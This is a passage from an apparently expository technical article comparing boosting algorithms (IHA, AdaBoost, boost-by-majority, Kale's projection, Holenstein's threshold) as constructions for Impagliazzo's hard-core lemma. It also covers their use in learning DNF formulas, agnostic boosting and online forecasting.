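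The factor of 2 in the advantage is for convenience. Any fixed factor above 1 works if 2ⁿ is large enough compared with s'. To end with advantage γ on the set, we can start with a measure on which circuits have advantage at most γ/2, as Rubinfeld and Forbes do. If the booster's number of rounds grows as 1/γ², halving the advantage makes k four times as large and s' about a quarter as large.

However, if there are so many circuits of size s' that the union bound exceeds ½, this calculation no longer proves that a suitable set exists, although the measure is still hard-core. In the example, the calculation works for n = 48 but not for n = 47. A sharper inequality would lower this threshold.

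### Why AdaBoost fails as a hard-core construction

AdaBoost needs few rounds and combines its hypotheses with a simple weighted vote, so k and h cause no difficulty. The trouble is d.

Suppose the latest hypothesis has error ε on the current distribution. AdaBoost multiplies the probability of each input the hypothesis gets wrong by √((1 − ε)/ε) and the probability of each input it gets right by √(ε/(1 − ε)). It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

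Before the update, the mistakes had total probability ε. After the multiplication, their total is

ε · √((1 − ε)/ε) = √(ε(1 − ε)).

The total weight of the correctly classified inputs goes from 1 − ε to the same value as the mistakes' weight, so rescaling puts half the probability on each group. This makes the old hypothesis no better than random guessing under the new distribution, as in the second step of Schapire's construction. *Notes 15*, from a course at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, calls this the key idea of the update.

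If the hypothesis errs on only one input, that input now has probability ½. With n = 20, this is 524,288 times its uniform probability. In general, d is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the density that the theorem guarantees is at most 2/2ⁿ.

This guarantee is nearly trivial because every distribution has density at least 1/2ⁿ, so it adds little to Schapire's observation that some hard distribution exists. A set of two inputs cannot be hard, because a constant predicts f perfectly if f has the same value on both, and otherwise some input bit or its negation does. Any hard-core measure must therefore be denser than the guarantee requires, but the conversion does not show how much denser.

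A δ-hard function has no small circuit that makes only one mistake, unless δ is as small as 1/2ⁿ, so hardness rules out this exact case in the proof. But AdaBoost can also concentrate its weight gradually.

After rescaling, each mistake multiplies an input's probability by 1/(2ε). Suppose every hypothesis has error ε = 0.45 on its own distribution, and 100 in a row are wrong on some input x₀. The probability of x₀ is then about 37,600 times its uniform value, so the density is at most 0.000027, whatever δ is.

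The hardness of f does not prevent this either. About n extra gates can change a circuit's answer on x₀ alone, so a weak learner could make every circuit wrong on x₀ while losing almost no advantage, as long as x₀ has little of the total weight. We cannot choose which circuits the assumption supplies, so the proof must cover this case.

IHA avoids the problem by capping every weight at 1 and stopping when the density falls below δ. Barak and colleagues keep AdaBoost's multiplicative updates but restore the density after each one.

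The bound d is also useful when some training labels are wrong. Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, considers a weak learner that can tolerate 10% corrupted examples, trained on data in which 1% are corrupted. If d is at most 10, the corrupted examples never make up more than 10% of the total weight. If d is 20, they may make up 20%, and the weak learner may fail. Servedio cites Thomas Dietterich's suggestion that AdaBoost does badly on noisy data because it puts a great deal of weight on a few noisy examples.

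### The measure depends on the correct answers

The theorem shows that hard inputs exist but does not provide a way to recognise them. A booster sets the weight of x by checking which hypotheses were right on x, and this requires f(x). In the notation of holdenlee's notes, the final predictor is a function of the hypotheses alone, while the hard-core measure is a function of the hypotheses and f.

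IHA's filter computes each weight from the pair (x, f(x)) and the earlier hypotheses, so it can weight labelled examples but not a new input without a label.

In IHA, computing the weights without f(x) would in fact be as hard as computing f. Suppose that the run has completed an odd number of rounds, so that no vote is tied. If the majority vote is wrong on x, the weight of x is 1. If the vote is right, the weight is below 1. So f(x) can be computed as follows:

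1. Take the majority vote of the circuits chosen so far.
2. Test whether M(x) = 1.
3. If it is, reverse the vote. Otherwise, keep it.

If a circuit B that sometimes errs replaces the exact test in step 2, the procedure gives the wrong value of f exactly where B is wrong. If B, the circuits in the vote and the gates that combine them use at most s gates in total, the hardness of f implies that B errs on at least a fraction δ of inputs. Recognising the full-weight inputs is therefore also mildly hard for circuits of size somewhat less than s.

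The three-bit example that got stuck after 95 rounds shows the same relationship. The vote equals x₁, and the two inputs with full weight are those with x₂ = x₃ = −1. Reversing x₁ on these two inputs gives f exactly. Testing whether x₂ = x₃ = −1 is simple, but this test is not one of the allowed predictors, and no weighted vote of the allowed predictors computes f.

Some functions have a hard-core set that is easy to recognise. If f is constant on inputs that begin with 1 and extremely hard on those that begin with 0, the first bit identifies a hard-core set of density ½. The conversion theorem doesn't guarantee that the measure it provides corresponds to such a set.

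Converting the measure M to a set S makes recognition even harder. Given f, the list of circuits chosen by the booster determines every weight in M. Membership in S also depends on a separate random choice for each input, so S may have no description much shorter than a list of its members.

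## Choosing the booster: rounds against density

By the conversion theorem, a booster gives a good hard-core measure if it needs few rounds (small k) and keeps its distributions smooth (small d). IHA keeps d small but may need about 1/(δ²γ²) rounds. AdaBoost needs only about log(1/δ)/γ² rounds, but its d has no useful upper bound. The learning theorist Yoav Freund proved that no booster can improve on AdaBoost's number of rounds by more than a constant factor.

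### Boost-by-majority

Freund's 1990 boost-by-majority algorithm fixes the number of rounds k in advance. It sets the weights as if each remaining vote were independently correct with probability ½ + γ. Under this assumption, the weight of x is the probability that the next vote will decide whether the final majority is correct on x.

Suppose that k = 5, γ = 0.05 and three rounds are over. An input with three correct votes already has a majority, and an input with none can no longer get one, so both have weight 0. An input with two correct votes needs one more, so the fourth vote decides the outcome only if the fifth is wrong, which gives a weight of 0.45. An input with one correct vote needs both remaining votes, so its weight is 0.55.

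To see why the final vote is accurate, let Φ be the average, over all inputs x, of the probability that the final majority is wrong on x, under the same assumption about future votes. If x has weight w, a right vote lowers that probability for x by (½ − γ)w and a wrong vote raises it by (½ + γ)w. The new circuit is right on at least a ½ + γ fraction of the total weight, so the reductions at least cancel the increases and Φ never rises. Before the first round, Φ is the probability that at most half of k such coin flips are right, which is at most exp(−2γ²k) by Hoeffding's inequality. After the last round, no votes remain, so Φ is the actual error. Therefore ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) rounds are enough, or 461 for δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05.

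Boost-by-majority does worse on density. In IHA, every input that the vote gets wrong has full weight, so the density cannot fall below the error. Boost-by-majority gives little weight to inputs that most circuits have got wrong, because one more vote is unlikely to correct the majority. The total weight can therefore be small while the error is still above δ. Klivans and Servedio, using an analysis by Jeffrey Jackson, give a density of order δ².

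### The filtering booster

In 1995 Freund published a version that works directly with random examples, selecting them with a filter like IHA's. When the average weight is very low, the filter discards almost every example it draws, and the booster adds coin flips to the vote instead of hypotheses.

A fair coin flip has no advantage, so it raises Φ, on average by γ times the average weight. Suppose that the booster uses coin flips only when the average weight is below a threshold θ. Over k rounds they raise Φ by at most kγθ. This is of order δ if θ is about δ/(kγ), which is about δγ/log(1/δ) because k is about log(1/δ)/γ². The booster calls the weak learner only when the average weight is above θ. No weight exceeds 1, so the density is then at least of order δγ/log(1/δ), which is the bound that Klivans and Servedio use.

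Ignoring constants, boost-by-majority guarantees a higher density than the filtering booster when δ ln(1/δ) is greater than γ. For γ = 0.05, the two bounds cross near δ = 0.011, and at δ = 0.001 boost-by-majority guarantees a density of 0.000001, while the filtering booster guarantees about seven times as much.

### Combining the two

The weakness of boost-by-majority is the factor δ², which does no harm if the target error is a constant. The filtering booster has a factor γ in its density, which does no harm if the advantage is a constant. Freund had described a two-level booster in 1992, and Klivans and Servedio showed that it avoids both problems:

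1. Boost-by-majority calls the weak learner, which has advantage γ, and brings the error down to ¼.
2. The filtering booster uses the whole of step 1 as its own weak learner, with advantage ¼, and brings the error down to δ.

Because its weak learner has constant advantage, the filtering booster needs only about log(1/δ) rounds, and its distributions have density of order δ/log(1/δ). In each round, boost-by-majority has a target error of ¼ instead of δ, so it makes about 1/γ² calls and raises the largest weight by at most another constant factor. The two levels together make about log(1/δ)/γ² calls, and the density stays of order δ/log(1/δ). The final circuit is a majority vote over majority votes.

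The density is still lower than IHA's by a factor of log(1/δ). Kale reports that Klivans and Servedio's best bound closes this gap by accumulating small hard-core sets. Suppose H is a hard-core set of density μ ≤ δ/2. Every circuit of size s errs on at least a fraction δ of all inputs, and at most a fraction μ of all inputs lie in H, so the circuit errs on at least a fraction δ − μ outside H. This means f is still mildly hard there, and the conversion gives another hard-core set disjoint from H. A circuit's accuracy on the union is an average of its accuracies on the parts, so its advantage is still at most γ. Repeating the step until the density passes δ/2 leaves s' at the same order as before.

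### Reweighting and projecting

Kale found a way to reach density δ with a single booster. His algorithm reweights the inputs in nearly the same way as AdaBoost. After each update it moves the distribution back to the nearest δ-smooth one. With N = 2ⁿ inputs, it works as follows:

1. Give every input probability 1/N.
2. Take a circuit with advantage γ on the current distribution.
3. Multiply the probability of each input that the circuit gets right by 1 − γ/4, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.
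4. If any probability is now above 1/(δN), replace the distribution q with the δ-smooth distribution p that is closest to it.
5. Return to step 2 until there are ⌈8 ln(1/δ)/γ²⌉ + 1 circuits, then output their majority vote.

"Closest" in step 4 means that p has the smallest **relative entropy** to q, where

RE(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

This projection is easy to compute. We lower the largest probability to the cap 1/(δN) and scale up the others so that the total is 1 again. If another input is then above the cap, we cap that one too and scale up the rest from their original values.

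For example, with eight inputs and δ = ½ the cap is 0.25. Suppose the probabilities after step 3 are 0.38, 0.22, 0.12, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. Capping only the first and rescaling the rest would raise the second to 0.266, so both must be set to 0.25. The other six must then sum to 0.5 instead of 0.4, so each grows by a quarter, to 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05.

The projection keeps the density at δ or above, but we need to check that it doesn't undo the progress of the reweighting. Let E be the set of inputs on which the final vote is wrong, and suppose that E has density at least δ. Let u be the uniform distribution on E. Kale's proof tracks the relative entropy from u to the booster's current distribution:

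- At the start it is ln(N/|E|), which is at most ln(1/δ).
- If step 3 multiplies by 1 − η, with η at most ½, the reweighting lowers it by at least η(γ − η/2) per round on average. The reason is that each circuit is right on at least ½ + γ of the current distribution, while over all rounds the circuits are on average right on at most half of E. The reweighting therefore shifts probability towards E.
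- The projection never raises it, because u is itself δ-smooth. Projecting onto a convex set in this way never moves a distribution further from any member of the set.

Relative entropy is never negative, so the number of rounds T satisfies Tη(γ − η/2) ≤ ln(1/δ). With η = γ this gives T ≤ 2 ln(1/δ)/γ², which is 1,842 for δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. After more rounds than that, E must have density below δ.

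Kale's own choice, η = γ/4, needs 7,370 rounds for these values but proves slightly more. On at least a 1 − δ fraction of inputs, at least a ½ + γ/4 fraction of the circuits are right, while the hard-core lemma only requires more than half.

The bound contains a logarithm because δ affects the argument only through the starting distance, ln(1/δ). Kale compares his result with SmoothBoost, Servedio's earlier smooth booster, which needs about 1/(δγ²) rounds. Kale's algorithm also outputs a plain majority vote, so its circuit is simpler than the two-level booster's.

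### Finding the circuits efficiently

Kale's projection works on a list of all 2ⁿ probabilities, which an efficient algorithm cannot store. Barak and colleagues therefore used an approximate projection in their uniform version of the lemma, where an algorithm has to find the circuits.

They work with measures instead of distributions. Every input starts with weight δ. After each round, the algorithm multiplies the weights of the inputs that the circuit got right by 1 − γ, which lowers the density below δ. To restore it, the algorithm multiplies all the weights by a common factor c and cuts off anything above 1:

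M(x) becomes min(1, c·M(x)).

With the smallest c that brings the density back to δ, this is exactly the projection under relative entropy extended to measures, so finding the projection only requires finding c. One update multiplies each weight by at least 1 − γ, so c lies between 1 and 1/(1 − γ). The algorithm finds c by binary search, estimating the density for each candidate value from random inputs. This takes on the order of 1/(δγ⁴) inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 1.6 million for δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. A slightly high estimate of c is acceptable because the proof allows a small increase in relative entropy each round.

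The algorithm only has to store the circuits and one value of c per round. To compute the weight of x, it starts from δ and replays the updates.

Suppose δ = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and each circuit is right on exactly 55% of the current weight. In the first round the weights of the correct inputs fall from 0.1 to 0.095, and the density falls to 0.09725. Multiplying by c ≈ 1.028 gives weights of 0.0977 for the correct inputs and 0.1028 for the rest. An input that every circuit gets wrong gains about 2.8% per round, reaches the cap of 1 after about 83 rounds and stays there. Its probability is then 10 times the uniform value, the highest that δ = 0.1 permits.

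The number of rounds is at most (4/γ²) ln(1/δ) + 1, or about 3,685 for these values. Thomas Holenstein's earlier uniform version produced circuits larger by a factor polynomial in 1/δ. Barak and colleagues reduced that factor to log(1/δ).

### Reaching density 2δ

Some δ-hard functions have a small circuit that errs on about a δ fraction of inputs. On any set much denser than 2δ, these errors make up clearly less than half of the set, so the circuit has an advantage there.

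Holenstein (2004), in *Key Agreement from Weak Bit Agreement*, was the first to reach this limit. Holenstein assumes, for contradiction, that on every measure of density 2δ some small circuit has advantage γ. Von Neumann's min-max theorem for two-player games then gives a single collection of circuits such that, for every set S of density 2δ, a random circuit from the collection is right on a random input from S with probability above ½.

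A plain majority vote over this collection has error below 2δ, because a set of errors with density 2δ would contradict the property just stated. But contradicting δ-hardness requires error below δ, which Holenstein achieves by changing the number of votes needed for the answer 1.

Suppose there are 15 inputs, 20 circuits and δ = 0.1, so that a set of density 2δ has three inputs. Only 9 circuits are right on each of two inputs, and at least 13 are right on each of the other 13. The majority is wrong on two inputs, an error of 13.3%. Suppose the correct answer is 1 on the first of these two inputs, which has 9 votes for 1, and 0 on the second, which has 11 votes for 1. If the combined circuit instead answers 1 whenever at least 8 circuits do, it is right on the first input but still wrong on the second. It stays right on the 13 easier inputs, because those with correct answer 0 have at most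 7 votes for 1. The error falls to 6.7%.

The lead on an input x is the fraction of circuits that are right on x minus the fraction that are wrong. Let S be the 2δ fraction of inputs with the smallest leads, and let φ be the largest lead in S. The average lead in S is positive, so φ is positive too. The combined circuit picks a random threshold t between −φ and φ and answers 1 if the share of votes for 1 minus the share for 0 is at least t. Outside S the lead is at least φ, so the answer is always right. On an input in S with lead a, the answer is right with probability at least ½ + a/(2φ). Since the average of a over S is positive, the circuit is right on more than half of S on average. Its expected error is therefore below δ, and some fixed t does at least as well.

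The drawback is the size of the collection. The min-max theorem gives a probability distribution over circuits, and Holenstein samples from it until the share of correct answers is close to its expected value on every input at once. With 2ⁿ inputs, this takes a number of circuits proportional to n/γ². In the notation used here, s' is about γ²s/(8n) and the collection has 8n/γ² circuits, which is 153,600 for n = 48 and γ = 0.05.

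Barak and colleagues outline how to avoid this loss. If the booster keeps its measures at density 2δ, the relative-entropy argument for boosting applies to any set of density 2δ, not only to a set of errors. So the circuits from about log(1/δ)/γ² rounds have the property that Holenstein gets from the min-max theorem, and his change of threshold works on them directly. This gives density 2δ with s' of order γ²s/log(1/δ). Kumar nevertheless lists density 2δ only with Holenstein's larger loss.

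In *A Uniform Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography*, Vadhan and Zheng (2013) claim a proof of the uniform lemma with both optimal density and optimal size loss. They note that earlier proofs did not achieve all the optimal parameters together. Their proof replaces the min-max theorem in Holenstein's argument with an algorithm based on the same reweighting and approximate projection.

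*Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* achieves a density close to 2δ. Its booster gives full weight to every input that the current vote gets wrong. It also tests the opposite of the current vote as a hypothesis, and adds that hypothesis if it has an advantage on the current weights. If it has no advantage, the vote's errors carry at most about half of the total weight, so the density is at least about twice the error. These extra steps make the final circuit more complicated than a majority vote.

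Holenstein needed the full 2δ for a problem in cryptography. Alice and Bob have a protocol that leaves each with a bit, and the two bits agree 90% of the time. When they agree, an eavesdropper can predict the bit with accuracy at most 1 − δ. Holenstein's method turns this into a shared secret key if the fraction of agreeing runs in which the bit looks random to the eavesdropper exceeds the ratio of disagreements to agreements, which is 1/9. Density 2δ meets this condition when δ exceeds 1/18, so the proof works for any eavesdropper accuracy below about 94.4%, whereas with density δ the same proof would require accuracy below about 88.9%.

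### The bounds side by side

The table omits constant factors, and L stands for ln(1/δ). The numbers are for δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, so L is about 2.3.

| Construction | Rounds or circuits | Density | s' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impagliazzo's IHA | 1/(δ²γ²) = 40,000 | δ = 0.1 | δ²γ²s = s/40,000 |
| SmoothBoost | 1/(δγ²) = 4,000 | δ = 0.1 | δγ²s = s/4,000 |
| Boost-by-majority | L/γ² ≈ 920 | δ² = 0.01 | γ²s/L ≈ s/920 |
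| Filtering booster | L/γ² ≈ 920 | δγ/L ≈ 0.002 | γ²s/L ≈ s/920 |
| Two-level combination | L/γ² ≈ 920 | δ/L ≈ 0.043 | γ²s/L ≈ s/920 |
| Kale; Barak and colleagues | L/γ² ≈ 920 | δ = 0.1 | γ²s/L ≈ s/920 |
| Holenstein | n/γ² = 400n | 2δ = 0.2 | γ²s/n = s/(400n) |
| Barak and colleagues, with Holenstein's threshold | L/γ² ≈ 920 | 2δ = 0.2 | γ²s/L ≈ s/920 |

If s is a billion gates, s' is 25,000 for IHA and about 1.1 million for the boosters with 920 rounds. Including the constants narrows this gap, since the proven limits are 26,667 rounds for IHA, 7,370 for Kale and about 3,685 for Barak and colleagues. At δ = 0.01 the gap is much larger, with limits of about 2.7 million rounds for IHA and about 7,400 for Barak and colleagues.

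Kale's algorithm is the natural choice for proving that a hard-core measure exists, with Holenstein's threshold added if a factor of two in density matters. The approximate projection of Barak and colleagues is better if an algorithm has to find the circuits. IHA remains reasonable when δ is a large constant. At δ = ¼, its proven limit is slightly below Kale's, and it computes each weight from a count of right and wrong votes, with no projection.

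Boost-by-majority on its own suits a weak learner that works equally well on every distribution, because density then doesn't matter and 461 rounds are enough in the example. If the weak learner slows down sharply as d grows, a booster that produces denser distributions can be faster overall even if it takes many more rounds.

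## Converting a hard-core construction into a booster

Impagliazzo designed IHA to prove a result about circuits, but its dense measures also suit a weak learner that slows down as d grows. To turn a hard-core construction into a usable booster, we need three things:

- **Explicit measures.** Given a labelled example (x, f(x)) and the circuits found so far, the learner can quickly compute the weight M(x). The density also has a known lower bound, so a filter doesn't discard too many examples.
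- **A combining rule.** After a known number of rounds, a rule that uses only the circuits' outputs gives error at most δ.
- **A way to find each circuit.** An efficient weak learner returns a circuit with advantage γ on every measure in the sequence.

The construction has to supply the first two. The third depends on the class of functions that f comes from, and the hard-core lemma doesn't help with it.

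Some proofs of the lemma don't construct the measures explicitly. Klivans and Servedio's comparison includes a non-constructive proof by Noam Nisan, with s' of order γ²s/log(1/(δγ)). For small δ, this proof loses much less circuit size than IHA. Nisan used the min-max theorem, as Holenstein later did, but the theorem only shows that a suitable probability distribution over circuits exists. To calculate that distribution directly, a learner would have to solve a game with a row for every small circuit and a column for every dense set of inputs.

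### Starting from any distribution

A booster in the usual sense must work for any starting distribution D, but IHA works only for the uniform distribution because it measures both density and error as fractions of all 2ⁿ inputs.

One remedy is to replace these fractions with probabilities under D. The density of M becomes its average weight for x drawn from D, and the filter draws its examples from D. To show that IHA stops, the proof limits the total gain of each input separately and then takes an average, so it also works with an average under D. The inputs that the final vote gets wrong still have weight 1, so their probability under D is still below δ. Vitaly Feldman's *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* notes that the hard-core lemma likewise holds for any D.

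Klivans and Servedio suggest another method, **boosting by sampling**:

1. Draw m labelled examples from D.
2. Run the construction on the uniform distribution over these m examples until the vote is right on all of them.
3. Use a bound on the complexity of the vote to show that it is also accurate on new inputs from D.

This makes Kale's algorithm practical as well, because its exact projection now works on a list of m probabilities instead of 2ⁿ.

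For step 3, suppose the weak learner chooses from 1,000 predictors, so there are at most 1000ᵀ majority votes of T predictors. A vote with error above δ on D is right on all m examples with probability at most (1 − δ)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−δm). By the union bound, the probability that any such vote passes the test is at most

1000ᵀ · e^(−δm).

With δ = γ = 0.1 and m = 170,000, Kale's algorithm with step size γ needs 2,409 rounds to get every example right. The bound is then about e^(16,641 − 17,000), or e^(−359), so the vote almost certainly has error at most 10% on D.

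The same calculation fails for IHA. The error on m examples is a multiple of 1/m, so getting every example right means setting the target error δ to 1/m. IHA's proven limit of 2/(3δ²γ²) rounds is then 2m²/(3γ²), or about 1.9 trillion in the example. A larger sample makes this worse, because T grows like m² while the exponent δm grows only like m. The density guarantee is also no longer useful, since a measure of density 1/m can have all its weight on one example.

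IHA should therefore stop at a sample error of δ/2. It then runs for at most 26,667 rounds, whatever the sample size, and its measures keep density at least δ/2. We now have to rule out votes with sample error at most 5% and true error above 10%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given vote with true error above 10% has sample error at most 5% with probability at most e^(−mδ²/2), so about 37 million examples are enough.

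If the class of predictors is infinite, its **VC dimension** replaces the logarithm of its size. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the predictors can give every possible combination of labels. Majority votes of T predictors from a class of VC dimension v have VC dimension at most Tv, up to logarithmic factors. *QuantumBoost* (Abbas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound and also stops at a sample error of δ/2.

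### Learning DNF formulas

Klivans and Servedio applied the conversion to Jeffrey Jackson's Harmonic Sieve, an algorithm that learns formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF) under the uniform distribution. A DNF formula is an OR of terms, where each term is an AND of variables or their negations. The algorithm uses **membership queries**, which let the learner choose an input x and ask for f(x). In 1994 it became the first algorithm to learn DNF formulas in this setting in time polynomial in n, the number of terms t and 1/δ.

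The weak hypotheses are parities. If we write true as +1 and false as −1, a parity is a product of some of the variables. For every DNF formula with t terms, and for every distribution, some parity or its negation has advantage at least 1/(4t + 2):

- Let q(x) be the number of terms that x satisfies. If f(x) = +1, then 2q(x) − 1 is at least 1. If f(x) = −1, it is exactly −1. So f(x)(2q(x) − 1) is always at least 1.
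- Each term is a combination of parities whose coefficients have absolute values that sum to 1. For example, "x₁ and not x₂" equals (1 + x₁ − x₂ − x₁x₂)/4, which is 1 when the term is true and 0 otherwise. So 2q − 1 is a combination of parities with total coefficient at most 2t + 1.
- Under any distribution, f times this combination averages at least 1. At least one parity must therefore have correlation at least 1/(2t + 1) with f, in absolute value, and the advantage is half the correlation.

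With ten terms, the advantage is at least 1/42, or about 2.4%. The weak-learning condition therefore holds on every distribution, but the learner must still find a good parity among 2ⁿ candidates.

An algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin efficiently finds a parity correlated with f under the uniform distribution. It groups the parities by which of the first few variables they contain, estimates the sum of squared correlations in each group, and discards the groups with small sums. It then splits the remaining groups by the next variable. To estimate the sums, it compares values of f on pairs of inputs that differ only in the first few bits. Random examples rarely form such pairs, so the learner needs queries.

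For another distribution D, Jackson moves the weights into the function. The correlation of f with a parity under D equals the uniform correlation of that parity with

g(x) = 2ⁿD(x)f(x).

The values of g lie between −d and d, where d is the largest factor by which D raises an input above its uniform probability. A larger d slows the search because the estimates average quantities with a wider range, so they need more samples, and because the squared correlations have a larger sum, so more groups survive. The lecture notes *Lecture 14* (2005) give a running time polynomial in the largest value of g, which is at most 1/δ for a smooth booster. In Klivans and Servedio's analysis, one call takes about n·t⁶·d⁶ steps.

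The total time is this cost multiplied by the number of rounds. Since γ is about 1/t, a factor of 1/γ² in the rounds becomes t². The table omits constant and logarithmic factors:

| Booster | Rounds | d | Steps per call | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boost-by-majority (Jackson) | t² | 1/δ² | n·t⁶/δ¹² | n·t⁸/δ¹² |
| IHA | t²/δ² | 1/δ | n·t⁶/δ⁶ | n·t⁸/δ⁸ |
| Two-level booster | t² | 1/δ | n·t⁶/δ⁶ | n·t⁸/δ⁶ |

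At δ = 0.1, IHA needs 100 times as many rounds as boost-by-majority, but each call is a million times faster, so the total time falls by a factor of 10,000. The two-level booster reduces it by another factor of 100, though its output is a majority of majorities of parities instead of a single majority. The booster of Barak and colleagues has about the same number of rounds and the same smoothness, so it should match this bound with a single majority.

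These bounds are still far from practical. For t = 5 and δ = 0.1, again ignoring constants and logarithms, querying all 2ⁿ inputs takes fewer steps than Jackson's bound until n reaches 65. The crossover is at n = 51 for IHA and n = 44 for the two-level booster.

Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon, in *More Efficient PAC-learning of DNF with Membership Queries Under the Uniform Distribution*, replaced the search for parities with a faster one, based on a later algorithm by Levin. Its running time grows only as t²d² and depends on r, the number of variables that affect f, instead of on n. Boost-by-majority then takes about r·t⁴/δ⁴ steps in total, and the two-level booster about r·t⁴/δ². With this weak learner, IHA would also take about r·t⁴/δ⁴ steps, so it would no longer be faster than boost-by-majority. Its extra 1/δ² rounds are worthwhile only when the running time of a call rises steeply with d.

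### Changing labels instead of weights

Jackson had to extend the parity search to non-uniform distributions, but Feldman showed that a booster can keep the input distribution and change the labels instead. The learner draws x from the same distribution but flips the label f(x) with probability (1 − M(x))/2, the same noise that Gopalan and colleagues use in their masking channels. A predictor's correlation with the noisy labels then equals its correlation with f on M times the density of M.

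For DNF formulas, the ordinary search for parities on the uniform distribution is now enough, but the running time still depends on the density. A parity with correlation 1/(2t + 1) on a measure of density δ has a correlation of only δ/(2t + 1) with the noisy labels, so the search has to be more precise. With the Goldreich–Levin search, the total running time in Feldman's analysis is about n·t⁸/δ⁸, the same as for IHA, but the proof is simpler.

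Changing labels also allows boosting when no allowed function fits the data. In **agnostic learning**, the labels may be arbitrary, and the aim is an error close to b, the lowest error of any function in the allowed class. A weak agnostic learner with parameters α and γ returns a hypothesis with advantage at least γ whenever some allowed function has advantage at least α on the labels.

Feldman proved that hard-core constructions with the optimal density 2δ give agnostic boosters. Let c be the best allowed function, and take a measure M of density μ:

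1. The function c errs on a fraction b of inputs, and no weight exceeds 1. These errors therefore contribute at most b to the density, and the correct answers contribute at least μ − b.
2. The correlation of c with the noisy labels is the difference between the two contributions, so it is at least μ − 2b. Its advantage is at least μ/2 − b.
3. If μ is at least 2(b + α), this advantage is at least α, so the weak agnostic learner must return a hypothesis with advantage γ on the noisy labels.
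4. On M itself, the advantage of this hypothesis is γ/μ, which is at least γ. The construction can therefore use it for the next round.

A construction with Holenstein's density of 2δ can thus continue until δ = b + α. If the best function errs on 10% of inputs and α = 0.05, the final error is 15%. A construction with Impagliazzo's density of δ is guaranteed to find hypotheses only while δ is at least 2(b + α), so by the same argument its final error is twice as large, or 30% in this example.

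Feldman's own booster does this directly. It keeps a score h(x) between −1 and 1 for each input, starting at 0, and gives x the weight min(1, |f(x) − h(x)|). After each successful call, it adds γ times the new hypothesis to h and clips h to [−1, 1]. Each input has a penalty of (f − h)² if |f − h| is at most 1, and 2|f − h| − 1 otherwise. The average penalty starts at 1 and falls by at least 3γ² with each successful call, so there can be at most 1/(3γ²) successful calls, or 133 for γ = 0.05. This limit doesn't depend on δ, because γ is now the advantage on the noisy labels, which is harder to achieve than the same advantage on M when M is sparse.

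Because the inputs always come from the same distribution, the weak learner has to work only on that distribution. It must be agnostic, though, meaning that it has to handle any labels, which is a much stronger assumption than handling labels from a monotone function. The booster is therefore consistent with Kearns and Valiant's result that monotone functions are weakly but not strongly learnable on the uniform distribution. Their weak learner only has to handle labels from a monotone function, and the booster's noisy labels no longer come from one.

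If the weak agnostic learner works on every distribution, reweighting the inputs gives a lower error. The best function has advantage at least α on M as long as μ is at least 2b/(1 − 2α). The final error is then close to b/(1 − 2α), which is 11.1% in the example instead of 15%.

The assumption about noise also determines how accurate a booster can be when random errors corrupt labels that come from an allowed function. In *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, Kalai and Servedio (2005) give a booster that brings the error close to the noise rate. They also prove that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no efficient booster that uses the weak learner as a black box can do better. They avoid this limit by assuming a slightly stronger weak learner.

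A weak agnostic learner avoids it too. Suppose each label is wrong independently with probability 0.1. A hypothesis that differs from f on a fraction e of inputs disagrees with a fraction 0.1 + 0.8e of the noisy labels. An agnostic booster with α = 0.01 reduces this fraction to about 0.11, so e is at most about 1.25%, well below the 10% noise rate.

### Boosting a stream of forecasts

So far the learner has had a fixed distribution or a fixed sample. In *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, Noarov and Roth (2026) proved a similar result for a stream of cases that need not follow any distribution. In each round the forecaster sees an input x, announces a probability p that the label is 1, and then sees the label y, which is 0 or 1. An adversary may choose the inputs and labels in response to earlier forecasts.

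Each round has weight w = |y − p|, the chance of error if the forecaster guesses 1 with probability p. If the forecasts are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and the labels are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Their average, 0.35, is both the expected error rate and the density of the weighting, so a persistently high error produces a smooth weighting.

The remaining requirement is that no weak predictor has much advantage on these weights. The label can be written as σ = 2y − 1, which is +1 or −1, and then wσ = y − p in both cases. So a predictor's weighted correlation with the labels depends only on its correlation with the forecast errors y − p. If no weak predictor correlates much with these errors, the weights form a hard-core measure on the rounds so far.

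The Defensive Booster, as Noarov and Roth call their algorithm, keeps these correlations small with a single online weak learner:

1. The weak learner outputs a prediction ĥ between −1 and 1. Over time, its predictions correlate with the forecast errors nearly as well as the best fixed predictor does.
2. The algorithm forms a linear function F(μ) = aĥ + bθμ, where μ = 2p − 1 is the forecast on a scale from −1 to 1. Simple updates set a, b and θ. The second term tests whether the forecasts correlate with their own errors.
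3. It chooses μ so that F(μ) = 0. If there is no such μ between −1 and 1, it chooses 1 when F is positive and −1 when F is negative.

For example, if F(μ) = 0.15 − 0.3μ, then μ = 0.5 and the forecast is p = 0.75. With this choice, F(μ)(σ − μ) is never positive, whatever the label. Evidence against the forecasts therefore cannot build up from the two tests combined, and the updates of a and b keep it from building up from either test alone. Since ĥ does nearly as well as the best weak predictor, no weak predictor can correlate much with the errors.

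If the average error after T rounds is ρ, every weak predictor has advantage at most

A/(2√(ρT)) + B/(4ρT)

on the mistake weights. For N predictors, A grows like √(log N) and B like log N. With A = 8, B = 20, T = 100,000 and ρ = 0.1, the advantage is at most about 4.1%. Conversely, if every weighting of density δ has a predictor with advantage γ, the error falls to δ after about 1/(γ²δ) rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Just as a run of IHA ends in either an accurate vote or a hard-core measure, the stream here yields either a low error or a smooth weighting on which all the weak predictors do badly.

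The forecaster runs the same way whether or not the weak-learning condition holds. If the condition fails, the squared error of the forecasts is still close to that of the best bounded linear combination of weak predictors. Noarov and Roth also give a version that provides both guarantees on every interval of rounds, so a stretch of high error shows when weak learning failed. This version runs at most 18 copies of the weak learner for T = 100,000.

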